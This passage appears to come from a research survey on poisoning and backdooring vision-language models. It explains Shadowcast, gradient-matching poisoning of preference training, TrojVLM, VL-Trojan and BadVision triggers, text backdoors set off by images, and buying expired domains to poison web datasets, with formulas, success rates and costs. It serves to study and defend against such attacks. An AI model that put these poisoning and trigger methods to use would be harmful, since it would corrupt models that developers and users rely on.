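The training run was very short. The model went through the 3,500 pairs once, in about 28 batches of 128, so when 50 pairs were poisoned, each batch contained about two of them. The CLIP-type models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned went through their data 30 times.

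Since the clean set always had 3,500 pairs, the experiments can't show whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the data. If it depends on the share, poisoning LLaVA's own instruction-tuning set at 1.4% would take about 2,200 pairs, which one graphics card could compute in a little over two days.

### False claims in fluent prose

A generative model can also give reasons for a false answer. Xu and colleagues tested two further tasks, which they call persuasion attacks. These aimed to make the poisoned model describe burgers and chips as healthy food, and playing video games as good for children's physical health. The method is the same, except that the rewritten captions explain why the food or activity in the picture is healthy. Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to judge whether each answer made the intended claim.

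Xu and colleagues report that both attacks worked, but the video-game result needs to be compared with a baseline. The model trained only on clean data already called video games good for physical health for about half of the test images. A success rate of 80% on this task would therefore mean a net change in only about 30% of the answers.

Eleven people rated answers from the clean model and two poisoned ones. They agreed with GPT-3.5-turbo 99% of the time on whether an answer made the intended claim. They found the poisoned models' answers coherent and mostly relevant to the picture, with a slight drop in relevance for junk food.

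These ratings are weak evidence of persuasion. People were told to ignore factual correctness when they scored coherence and relevance, and they were not asked whether an answer had changed their minds. Some of the answers would also be hard to believe with the picture in view. For example, one poisoned model described a picture of a burger and chips as fresh vegetables, including broccoli, with chicken or beef. This is expected, because training had tied embeddings like the burger's to descriptions of healthy meals. The error would be obvious to a user who can see the burger, but a blind user could miss it, as could software that acts on the text alone.

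### When the attacker has to guess

An outside attacker may not know which image encoder the developer uses or how the pictures are processed before training. To test the effect of not knowing the encoder, Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on poison computed with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose encoders differ from its own. The attack became weaker, but its success generally still rose with the amount of poison, except on the junk-food task with poison from MiniGPT-v2.

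Changes to the training pictures did not reliably stop the attack either. It still worked on all four tasks when the developer randomly resized and cropped the pictures, and on three of the four when they were compressed as JPEGs. An attacker who expects such processing can include it in the optimisation to help the perturbation survive. This made the attack more successful against cropping and, in most cases, against JPEG compression.

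Cropping and compression are routine processing steps. Xu and colleagues did not test any defence designed to find or remove poison, and they list this as a limitation.

### Does it survive on newer models?

Shadowcast's feature matching has failed in two later tests, although a different way of computing clean-looking poison has worked on newer models.

The first failure is in *BackdoorVLM*, which used the attack to try to make LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL call cars bananas, with 200 poisoned pairs and 20,000 clean examples. The success rate was 0.0% on both models. Too little poison probably wasn't the reason, because the poisoning rate was about 1%, and Xu and colleagues had exceeded 60% success with a slightly lower poisoning rate and far fewer poisoned pairs.

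*BackdoorVLM* attributes the failure to the choice of concepts. Shadowcast's label tasks swap similar things, such as two politicians or two dashboard lights, whereas a car and a banana have little in common. The clean data may also explain the failure. They came largely from everyday photographs, in which cars are common, and for this task the benchmark also kept correctly described pictures of cars so that backdoors would work only when their trigger was present. Shadowcast has no trigger, so those pictures train the model against the association that the poison is meant to create. The 3,500 descriptions in the original experiment probably included few check-engine lights, if any. Running the engine-light task on the larger dataset, with and without correctly labelled engine lights, would help to separate the two explanations.

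The second failure comes from a different kind of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives the model two answers to the same question and trains it to favour the better one. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poisoned this stage for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, using about 12,300 clean preference pairs. In one task, the attacker wants the trained model to call red traffic lights green. The poison consists of pictures of green lights, with "green" correctly marked as the preferred answer over "red".

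Jian and Yang choose the perturbation by its effect on training. Let $T$ be the model's average preference for the correct answer over the false one on pictures of red lights, measured in log-probability. If $g_T$ is the gradient of $T$ and $g_P$ the gradient of the training loss on the poison, one training step of size $\eta$ changes $T$, because of the poison, by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle g_T,\ g_P\rangle$$

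The attacker therefore perturbs the green-light pictures until the two gradients point in similar directions. Ordinary training on these pictures makes the model less likely to output "red" for red lights. This method, called gradient matching, requires the whole starting model's weights, not just the encoder's.

Jian and Yang compared it with feature matching and with openly false data, which swaps the preferred and rejected answers for pictures of the target. The table gives success rates on Qwen3-VL-2B.

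| Poison | Trump called Biden (2% poison) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red light called green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature matching, as in Shadowcast | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Gradient matching | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Swapped answers | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

Gradient matching did about as well as swapping the answers, although a person checking the data would see nothing wrong. Jian and Yang suggest that feature matching failed because answers in preference training differ in finer ways than class labels do. The last row of the table makes this doubtful, because swapped answers worked, and if a green light had the same embedding as a red one, preferring "green" for it would amount to a swapped answer. The perturbed pictures probably did not come close enough to the target in the features the language model uses. Feature matching was only a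 comparison method in both failed tests, so neither team had much reason to tune it.

Gradient matching also worked on the junk-food task, where 2% poison gave success rates of 97.0% on Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% on the 8B version and 48.5% on InternVL3.5-8B. The attack was much weaker when the poison was computed on a different model from the one being attacked. Poison computed on Qwen3-VL-2B succeeded between 12.5% and 59.0% of the time on three other models across the label tasks, compared with at most 0.5% for the same pairs without perturbations. JPEG compression kept success low on the car task even with more poison, but not on the other two tasks. Filters that look for unusual embeddings were hardly better than random selection at finding the poison. Another clean-label method, *CBV* (2026), worked on Qwen2.5-VL and three older models, but it uses a trigger.

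Training the image encoder could weaken feature matching. Xu et al. and *BackdoorVLM* both kept the encoder frozen in their Shadowcast tests. If the encoder is trained, the embeddings of the perturbed low-fuel lights and the genuine engine lights may move apart, and the false association would no longer carry over to the genuine lights. But training on the poison could also change the encoder itself, so the outcome is hard to predict without an experiment.

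### Poisoning one's own photographs

People may also perturb pictures to protect them. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP²-VL*, consider someone who collects another person's photographs from social media, adds captions giving that person's name, belongings and relationships, and fine-tunes a VLM on the captioned photographs. Anyone can then show the model a new photograph of the person and ask who it is. In their tests, LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned in this way revealed the person's identity 94.00% of the time.

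Their protection is for the owner to perturb the photographs before posting them, again with a budget of 8/255. Shadowcast moves a picture's embedding towards a concept that the attacker has chosen, whereas DP²-VL moves it away from where it started, towards the opposite direction. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between the original and the perturbed embedding, measured after the projector, the loss that the owner minimises is roughly

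$$e^{10c}-\log\frac{1-c}{2}$$

At $c = 0.5$ the first term is 148 and the second adds 1.4, so the loss mainly pushes the embedding away from the original. At $c = -0.5$ the first term is almost zero, and the second, now 0.29, provides most of the remaining pull towards the opposite direction. A model trained on such pictures learns to associate the name with embeddings that the person's unperturbed photographs don't have.

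When every training photograph was protected, the model revealed the identity only 2.14% of the time, or 7.19% when the questions asked about it more directly. Partial protection was much less effective:

| Share of photographs protected | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity revealed | 94.00% | 84.62% | 83.59% | 58.57% | 50.69% | 2.14% |

Each person in the dataset had about 25 images, some of which the researchers held back for testing. So when 80% of the images were protected, at most about five unprotected ones were enough to reveal the person's identity half the time. Most people have more than that online, in old posts and other people's albums.

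The person training the model can also process the photographs before training. JPEG compression at quality 50 raised the rate from 2.14% to 24.40%, and DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and reconstructs it with an image generator, raised it to 28.15%. Strong blurring raised it to 32.40%, but Miao and colleagues found that with heavy blur, models tended to repeat memorised information whatever the picture showed, so part of that figure may not reflect recognition.

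The protection also worked on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but Miao and colleagues computed separate perturbations for each model. Their results therefore don't show how well a single perturbation would protect a picture against several models, which matters because a person posting holiday pictures can't know which model a stranger will use.

In this case the person in the photographs poisons them to make training fail for anyone who misuses them. Perturbed pictures in a scraped dataset are therefore not proof of malice, and the developer's choice of defence also affects the pictures' owners. Discarding such pictures avoids the poison and keeps them out of the model, as the owner wanted. Cleaning them with a tool such as DiffPure and then training on them may remove an attack, but may also undo somebody's privacy protection.

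## Backdoor triggers in generative models

Shadowcast changes a model's answers about every photograph of its target, so anyone who uploads a photo of that target, such as a check-engine light, may notice the error. A backdoor, by contrast, stays hidden until a trigger appears, and the attacker controls when that happens. In a generative VLM, the trigger can be a patch on the image, a word in the question or a physical object in the scene, and the attacker can choose any text as the output.

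### Two training goals in one model

The clean training examples each have an image $X$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$. The poisoned ones have the trigger in the image $\tilde X$ or the question $\tilde q$, together with the attacker's answer $\tilde a$. If $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture minimises

$$-(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid X,q)\big]\;-\;\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\log p_\theta(\tilde a\mid \tilde X,\tilde q)\big]$$

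As in any backdoor attack, the first loss term trains normal behaviour and the second trains the backdoor behaviour. An attacker who only adds data cannot reweight the terms, so at a poisoning rate of 0.5% the second term has 0.5% of the weight. An attacker who runs the training can weight the two terms equally, however few poisoned examples there are.

The formula also shows that a trigger must change the model's internal representation of the input. If it didn't, the loss would be lowest when the model gave the attacker's answer a probability of about 0.5%, and the model would almost always give the normal answer.

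### Putting a fixed phrase into a fluent answer

Some backdoors replace the whole answer, but *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to add a phrase of the attacker's choice to an answer that still describes the picture correctly. The attack pastes a 20 × 20 pixel patch on each poisoned picture and inserts the phrase at a random point in the picture's reference captions.

If the phrase "banana" is inserted at random into the caption "a dog runs on grass", it can go in six places, counting both ends. A model that learned this pattern exactly would give "banana" a probability of 1/6 at the first place, 1/5 at the second if it had not yet appeared, and so on up to 1 at the last. After producing the phrase, the model must resume the caption where it left off. This conflicts with the language model's earlier training, in which few sentences continued that way. Lyu and colleagues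 found that ordinary training sometimes led to nonsense such as "eating a spoon", or to endless repetition of the phrase.

They therefore added a second loss. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th word-piece in the reference answer and $\bar e_i$ the embedding that the model predicts, the extra term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\bar e_i, e_i)$$

The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the exact reference word. The extra term gives partial credit for a word with a similar embedding, such as "puppy" for "dog", so it discourages output that departs from the picture's content.

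Lyu and colleagues mainly attacked BLIP-2, which joins an image encoder to a language model through an adapter called the Q-Former. They trained only the adapter. The attack success rate (ASR), measured as the share of answers with an exact match for the phrase, was 97.5% to 99.7% across five captioning and question-answering datasets. It was 95.6% to 98.6% on two similar models, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP.

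The captions also stayed accurate, as measured by CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches human ones. On the Flickr8k dataset, when the inserted phrase was a whole sentence, the backdoored model scored 114.7 on clean pictures and 114.3 on pictures with the patch, compared with 113.5 for an unpoisoned model. Without the extra loss, it scored 108.4 on patched pictures, with the same ASR. The extra loss helped only a little, and most of the fluency probably came from the poisoned captions, which keep the true description around the phrase.

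Lyu and colleagues deleted the phrase before measuring quality, so the scores for patched pictures do not reflect it. One phrase was "i have successfully attacked this model, lol", which any reader would notice. Another was a web address, which a reader might take for a source.

The attacker in *TrojVLM* controls all the data and the training run. The loss averages the clean and poisoned examples separately, which gives the two groups equal weight. The poisoning rates were also high, and caption quality fell slightly at 5% but recovered at 10%. These results apply to someone who publishes a tampered model, not to someone who slips a few examples into a developer's dataset.

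### Teaching a trigger through a frozen encoder

In *VL-Trojan*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can only add examples to the instruction-tuning data and knows nothing about the model except its image encoder. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model in which only the layers between the frozen image encoder and the frozen language model are trained. Each poisoned example had the answer "The image depicts a photo of a banana."

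An ordinary patch works badly here. A trainable encoder can learn to represent patched pictures differently, but a frozen one gives them nearly the same embeddings as before, and the layers after it then receive conflicting answers for similar inputs. VL-Trojan uses the encoder to compute a better patch. Let $v_i$ be the embedding of a clean picture, $\hat v_i$ its embedding with the patch, and $c_i$ the embedding of its correct text. The attacker minimises the average of

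$$\alpha\big[\cos(\hat v_i, v_i)+\cos(\hat v_i, c_i)\big]-\beta\cos(\hat v_i,\hat v_{i+1})$$

The bracket moves patched pictures away from their real content, and the last term pulls them toward each other. *BadCLIP++* also clusters patched pictures, but it places them near genuine pictures of the target because CLIP classifies by similarity. In a generative model, the trainable layers can link a distinct cluster to any text, so the cluster does not have to be near genuine pictures of bananas.

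With 116 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, this patch had an ASR of 99.94% on photographs from COCO. A plain patch reached 37.30%. A further test at half that poisoning rate separated the two parts of the objective:

| Trigger at 0.25% poison | ASR on COCO |
|---|---|
| Plain patch | 0.66% |
| Patch computed only to cluster the pictures | 16.64% |
| Patch computed only to move them from their content | 88.96% |
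| Patch computed for both | 96.68% |

Even 23 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 0.1%, gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. The attack remained effective when the user's prompt included several correctly answered examples, whereas the plain patch became less effective.

The results depend heavily on knowing the encoder. When Liang and colleagues computed the patch on each of three surrogate CLIP encoders instead, its ASR fell to 1.10%, 0.68% and 64.62%. Adding a short string of characters to the question as well restored it to between 97.72% and 99.78%, but the attacker then has to control both the picture and the text when the model is used.

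### Words, combinations and objects as triggers

A text trigger avoids the problem of the frozen encoder because a rare word already has its own embedding, so the language model can distinguish it from the start. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted text triggers in 13 open VLMs by fine-tuning on text alone. Each training set had 200 clean prompts and the same 200 with the trigger, a poisoning rate of 50%. When the goal was to make the model refuse a request or insult the user, the trigger succeeded at least 96.5% of the time on text-only prompts. A text trigger is useful only to an attacker who can influence the question.

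Attackers can also require two triggers at once. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DualKey, which activates only when both triggers are present. This makes accidental activation less likely, and a tester who tries either trigger alone sees normal behaviour. In VL-Trojan, the two triggers instead serve as backups for each other, and the computed patch works without the text when the attacker knows the encoder.

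An attacker who cannot edit the image file can use a physical object as the trigger. To activate the BadVLMDriver backdoor (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024), the attacker only has to put a red balloon where the car's camera will see it. Printed patches can also fool some models without poisoned training, but they exploit a weakness the model already has.

An everyday object such as a balloon can probably serve as a trigger without a computed pattern, because a pretrained encoder already represents a street with a balloon differently from one without. The poisoned images must still show the object from the distances and angles, and in the lighting, expected in use. A common object could also activate the backdoor by accident and expose it, for example if a child carried a balloon during a test drive. A rarer object would reduce this risk to the attacker but would be harder to explain if someone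 found it by the road.

### A backdoor inside the image encoder

Many developers download the same encoder and freeze it, so an attacker can plant a backdoor in the encoder without changing the rest of the model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) does this with a method called BadVision. The trigger is faint noise that can be added to any image and makes the encoder represent it as a different image chosen by the attacker.

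The attacker first leaves the encoder alone and computes noise $\Delta$, within a perturbation budget, that moves pictures as close as possible to the target picture $x_{tar}$. The second stage keeps the noise fixed and fine-tunes the encoder. With $g_0$ for the original encoder and $g$ for the tampered one, the main term to minimise is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(g(x_i+\Delta),\ g_0(x_{tar})\big)$$

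Other terms preserve the embeddings of clean pictures and make the encoder insensitive to other noise, which hides the backdoor from detectors that search for a trigger. Because of the first stage, the weights need to change only slightly.

Liu and Zhang report that BadVision achieves an attack success rate above 99% and causes a relative error of 77.6% in visual understanding across eight benchmarks. A VLM with the tampered encoder gives a freely worded description of the target picture and can answer follow-up questions about it consistently, which makes the deception more convincing than a fixed phrase repeated in every reply.

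Poisoned web data do not give an attacker this much control. Liu and Zhang also applied two data-poisoning attacks on CLIP, including the one by Carlini and Terzis. The largest increase in similarity between triggered pictures and a chosen target picture was from 0.232 to 0.265. Such attacks can link a patch to the word "banana", but a generative VLM uses a much more detailed representation, with more than 40,000 numbers in some models. A caption determines only a small part of that representation.

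| | VL-Trojan | TrojVLM | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | computed patch, optionally with added text | small patch | faint noise over the picture |
| Attacker controls | some training examples | data and training of the adapter | weights of the image encoder |
| Poisoning rate | 0.5% | 5%, 10% and above | does not apply |
| Output | fixed sentence | true caption plus a phrase | free description of a false picture |
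| Attack success rate | 99.8% to 99.9% | 95.6% to 99.7% | above 99% |

The attacks have almost the same success rates but require very different access. VL-Trojan requires the attacker to get poisoned examples into the developer's dataset. TrojVLM and BadVision require the victim to install something the attacker has trained. A developer can avoid BadVision by checking the encoder file against the original publisher's copy.

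### When use differs from training

An attacker who poisons a dataset often can't know what pictures and questions the finished model will receive. To test this, Liang and colleagues poisoned 0.16% of a dataset that teaches a model to spot differences between two pictures, then asked the model to caption single photographs. VL-Trojan still had an attack success rate of 99.98%. The plain patch's success rate fell from 37.30% to 26.80%, though the rate for a faint pattern blended into the picture rose slightly.

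Another attack, MABA (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), is designed to handle changes of domain. According to Wang and colleagues, it estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output, a technique called attribution, and uses these estimates to find triggers that do not depend on the domain and place them in the regions that matter most.

The text backdoors in *Under the Skin* faced a harsher change between training and testing. Training used no pictures, but Wang and colleagues tested the models first with a plain black picture and familiar prompts, then with COCO photographs and the prompt "Describe the image." The table gives the share of answers that showed the attacker's behaviour in four cases.

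| Model, trigger and behaviour | Text only | Black picture | Photograph, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B), "BadMagic" present, refusal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3 (4B), "OpenAI" present, insult | 96.5% | 91.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-3 (4B), three-part trigger present, insult | 99.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| InternVL-3 (14B), no trigger, refusal | 2.0% | 16.0% | 100% |

Of the 103 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour with a usable result on photographs, 96 had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99%. The more common problem for the attacker was that the backdoor activated without the trigger. In 28 of 102 combinations, the model refused or insulted the user more than half the time when the prompt was clean. The InternVL-3 (14B) model in the last row refused every request to describe a photograph, which its owner would notice immediately.

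The unusual training data may explain many of the false activations. Half of the examples trained the model to produce the attacker's output, and none of the normal examples included an image, so the model was never trained to respond normally to one. A poisoned instruction-tuning set with 99.5% clean image-question pairs would probably cause fewer false activations.

### Setting off a text backdoor with a picture

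Wang and colleagues prepared these text backdoors to test what they call backdoor infection, in which a picture activates a backdoor that the attacker planted through text. In most generative VLMs, the language model receives the projector's vectors and the word embeddings as one sequence. If the trigger word "OpenAI" has the embedding $\tau$, a picture whose vectors include $\tau$ might have the same effect as the word.

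The attacker therefore looks for a small change $\delta$ to the picture $x$. If $H(x)$ is the sequence of vectors that the picture produces and $S_\tau$ measures how closely a sequence matches the trigger's embedding, the search is

$$\max_{\delta}\ S_\tau\big(H(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The attack does not change the model or require a trigger in the user's question. But the model must already contain a text backdoor, and the attacker must know the backdoor's text trigger, the behaviour it causes, and the model's architecture and weights. These assumptions fit an attacker who can supply an image to a system with fixed prompts, and who either published the model or recognises a known backdoor in a public one.

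*Under the Skin* proves that an equally effective picture exists if a trigger vector works wherever it appears in the sequence and if the encoder and projector are invertible, so that for any vector the attacker wants, some picture produces it. Real encoders are not invertible, so the attacker has to search for a picture.

Most of the experiments test the second condition. Wang and colleagues replaced some of the picture's vectors with the trigger's embedding, without finding a picture that would produce those vectors. The table below counts results on photographs with 10% of the vectors replaced. It includes only combinations in which the behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers without a trigger, since no effect would be visible in a model that always refuses.

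| Model family | Combinations counted | At least 50% success with replaced vectors |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 20 | 6 |
| InternVL-3 | 16 | 4 |
| Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-3 | 15 | 8 |

The trigger affected success more than the family did. The single word "BadMagic" succeeded in 10 of its 13 combinations, and the phrase "Discussing 2024" in 3 of 20. The phrase consists of several word-pieces and always appeared at the start of the prompt in training. Its poor results suggest that position and order matter for some triggers, contrary to the assumption in the proof.

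Wang and colleagues also claim that infection can improve the ASR by up to 330%, in an attack on Gemma-3 (4B). They do not state the baseline, but one pair of their results fits. The text trigger "OpenAI" made this model insult the user in 18.5% of tests on photographs, and inserting ten copies of the trigger's embedding among the picture's vectors raised this to 80.0%. The relative gain is

$$\frac{80.0-18.5}{18.5}\approx 3.32$$

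or 332%. If this is the source of the claim, the comparison is with a text trigger that had mostly stopped working outside its training domain, since the same trigger had succeeded 96.5% of the time on text alone. The gain is also unstable. One copy gave 71.0%, five gave 27.0%, and replacing 10% of the vectors gave 23.0%, only slightly more than the text trigger.

Only one experiment searched for actual pictures. For each of eight backdoored models, Wang and colleagues took 100 photographs and allowed up to 500 steps per photograph. They found working pictures for five models:

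| Model and behaviour | Photographs that worked, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B), refusal | 100 |
| InternVL-3 (2B), refusal | 83 |
| InternVL-3 (1B), insult | 48 |
| Gemma-3 (4B), refusal | 4 |
| InternVL-3 (8B), refusal | 4 |

The other three models, two LLaVA models and a second version of Gemma-3 (4B), timed out. The eight models did not include Qwen-VL, so there is no evidence that a real picture can do what the replaced vectors did in that family. The perfect score needs a small correction because that LLaVA model also refused 16% of photographs with no trigger.

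The comparison method ignored the text trigger and used the whole model to search for any change to the picture that would cause the attacker's output. It succeeded on 195 of the 800 photographs, compared with 239 for infection. Knowing the backdoor therefore only modestly increased successes. The larger benefit was reduced computation. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, each step of infection took about a twentieth as much computation because it needed gradients only through the encoder and projector.

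The attack failed on Llama 3.2 (11B), whose language model receives picture vectors through separate cross-attention layers rather than in the same sequence as the words. Replacing as much as 90% of the picture's vectors never set off the backdoor, although typing the trigger still worked every time in three of the eight combinations. This result would be expected if infection depends on a shared sequence, but it comes from a single model.

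## Audits of real datasets and released models

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but an outside attacker first has to get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of several published datasets such an attacker could take over, and how much it would cost.

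### Buying the addresses behind a dataset

Maintainers publish most large image-text datasets as lists of captions and image URLs, and users download the images from those URLs. They don't distribute the images because the files take up too much space (several hundred terabytes for the five billion pairs in LAION-5B) and because copying them raises copyright and privacy problems. The list stays the same after publication, but whoever controls a URL can change the image it returns. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of attack split-view poisoning because the maintainer and later downloaders see different images at the same URL.

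The simplest way to gain control of images in a dataset is to buy an expired domain name that hosted some of them. The buyer can then replace every image the dataset lists on that domain, for everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The buyer cannot change the captions or add entries, but the maintainers' quality checks, such as the CLIP filter used for LAION-400M, covered only the original images.

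Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in each dataset in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found nothing, then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked them by images per dollar. The last column below shows each dataset's size multiplied by the share that $1,000 would buy.

| Dataset | Released | Entries | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
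|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,400 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 |

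Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M came out while the study was under way, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Its developers had taken nearly a year to collect it, long enough for some of the domains to lapse.

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. (Huang and colleagues quote $10, but the figure in the original paper is $60.) For LAION-400M, that share is about 40,000 pictures, at 0.15 cents each. That many pictures is twice the 20,000 pairs that a backdoor might need in a dataset of this size.

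The $60 figure is for images with any caption, but an attacker who wants a model to associate something with apples needs images whose captions mention apples, and these cost more. In a test of the whole attack, Carlini and colleagues found 1,000 suitable captions for each of ten ImageNet classes on domains that cost up to $1,000 in total, or as much as 10 cents per image-caption pair.

The researchers simulated the purchase on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten classes, they replaced the 1,000 pictures whose captions mentioned the class with one unrelated picture, then trained a CLIP-type model on the whole dataset. The model assigned six of the ten unrelated pictures to the class the attacker had chosen. In a second test, they used captions that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe, and nine of ten harmless pictures set off the safety filter supplied with the image generator Stable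 Diffusion.

Each picture's 1,000 poisoned pairs made up 0.00025% of the data. Carlini and Terzis had 40% success with three poisoned pairs in 3 million, so this was 2.5 times their poisoning rate but more than 300 times their number of pairs. If only the number mattered, 1,000 pairs should have succeeded almost every time, so dilution probably weakens targeted poisoning. However, the two experiments used different models, and ten targets is a small sample.

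An attacker who buys a domain can affect only later downloads. To estimate how many there would be, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received, returning a "not found" error to each. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains and made few other requests there. Even under these rules, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. For Conceptual Captions, the rules cut 2,401 IP addresses to 64.

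Text datasets have a related weakness, which matters for VLMs because they contain language models. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, which a program copies in a predictable order. A vandal can edit an article just before its turn, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if someone reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit times, without editing anything themselves, that an attacker could get false text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. They suggested randomising the order, or holding each snapshot back until moderators have had time to correct it.

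### What content hashes fix and what they cost

A maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each picture along with its address. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file $x$ into a short number $H(x)$, and finding a different file with the same number is practically impossible. Anyone who later downloads a file $x'$ from that address keeps it only if

$$H(x') = H(x)$$

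The maintainers of six datasets, including Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

Any change to a file changes its hash, so the check also rejects pictures that a website has only resized or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues compared the pictures collected for Conceptual Captions in 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would discard 62% of the available pictures to stop an attacker who could buy about 0.08% of them for $1,000. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because many users would rather have the extra data.

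A perceptual hash changes little when a picture is resized or re-encoded, so checking against one would retain most of those pictures. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but they offer little protection against deliberate tampering because an attacker can craft a poisoned picture whose hash matches the original's.

Even an exact hash shows only that a picture has not changed since someone computed the hash, so it will still match if the attacker posted the picture before the maintainers found it. Hashes also help only if people check them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one of the six verified them.

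Reviewers at a security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no flaw in an established defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset from the previous decade lacked these checks, as did three more released after their first draft. The objection concerns the attack's novelty rather than whether it would work.

### Has anyone already done it?

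To see whether anyone had used the attack, Carlini and colleagues also looked for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. They checked every domain in Conceptual Captions with more than ten pictures and found one match, owned by a domain speculator whose server answered every picture request with an advertisement. A model trained on a fresh download would have learned from advertisements with unrelated captions, though nobody had intended to poison it. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more candidates, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it.

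The same search was much harder in LAION-400M, because so much had changed for ordinary reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million pictures on 4.2 million domains differed from the original versions. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains, or only about 0.1% of them, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. They would probably have noticed a large, careless attack, but could easily have missed one that replaced a thousand pictures on a few domains.

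### An accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions

Huang and colleagues audited Conceptual Captions by training a CLIP-type model on it and using an outlier detector to rank the pictures by how isolated their embeddings were. They then inspected the most isolated pictures by hand. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the pictures they had replaced.

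Another 798 were near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They made up about 0.03% of the 2.3 million pairs that the researchers could still download, three times the poisoning rate at which a patch backdoor had succeeded on the same dataset.

Huang and colleagues suspected that so much repetition had made the cake act as a trigger. They tested this with a trigger-recovery method, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer for any picture it is added to. The pattern they found for their own model worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test pictures, and another for a public OpenCLIP model worked on 98.92%.

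This unintentional backdoor, as the researchers call it, is better evidence of susceptibility than of an attack. The caption describes the picture correctly, its wording suggests a set of stock icons that a website listed many times, and nobody is known to have intended models to respond to birthday cakes. The highly effective patterns were not in the training data. The researchers computed them from the finished models, so an attacker would need the model's weights and would then have to add the pattern to an input, which in practice makes it an adversarial patch.

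It is also unclear how much the repeated cakes contributed to the weakness. Such a search can often find a pattern that fools a model with no backdoor, so a high success rate does not identify the cause. Running the same search for captions that appear only once or twice would be a useful comparison. The link is even less certain for OpenCLIP, because that model was trained on data from Conceptual 12M, whereas the 798 cakes were counted in Conceptual Captions.

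Still, repetition on this scale can persist in a public dataset. Conceptual Captions had been available since 2018, and nobody had removed the cakes. If an attacker had added 300 patched pictures with accurate captions, those might have stayed in the dataset too.

### False captions from a captioning model

Many developers now replace web captions with new ones written by a VLM. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, examined the documentation of 13 image generators, which gave information about training data for ten of them. Of those ten, all eight released since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used captions written by a VLM, and six of the eight used a VLM that anyone can download.

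Recaptioning images with a VLM defeats the simplest poisoning attacks. If an attacker buys a domain and swaps a photograph of an apple for one of a dog, the VLM will describe a dog. But an attacker who can fool the VLM can make it write a false caption, which Wu and colleagues call adversarial mislabelling. In their example, the attacker perturbs a picture of a statue so that the VLM describes a cat, and an image generator trained on the pair learns to associate the word "cat" with pictures of statues.

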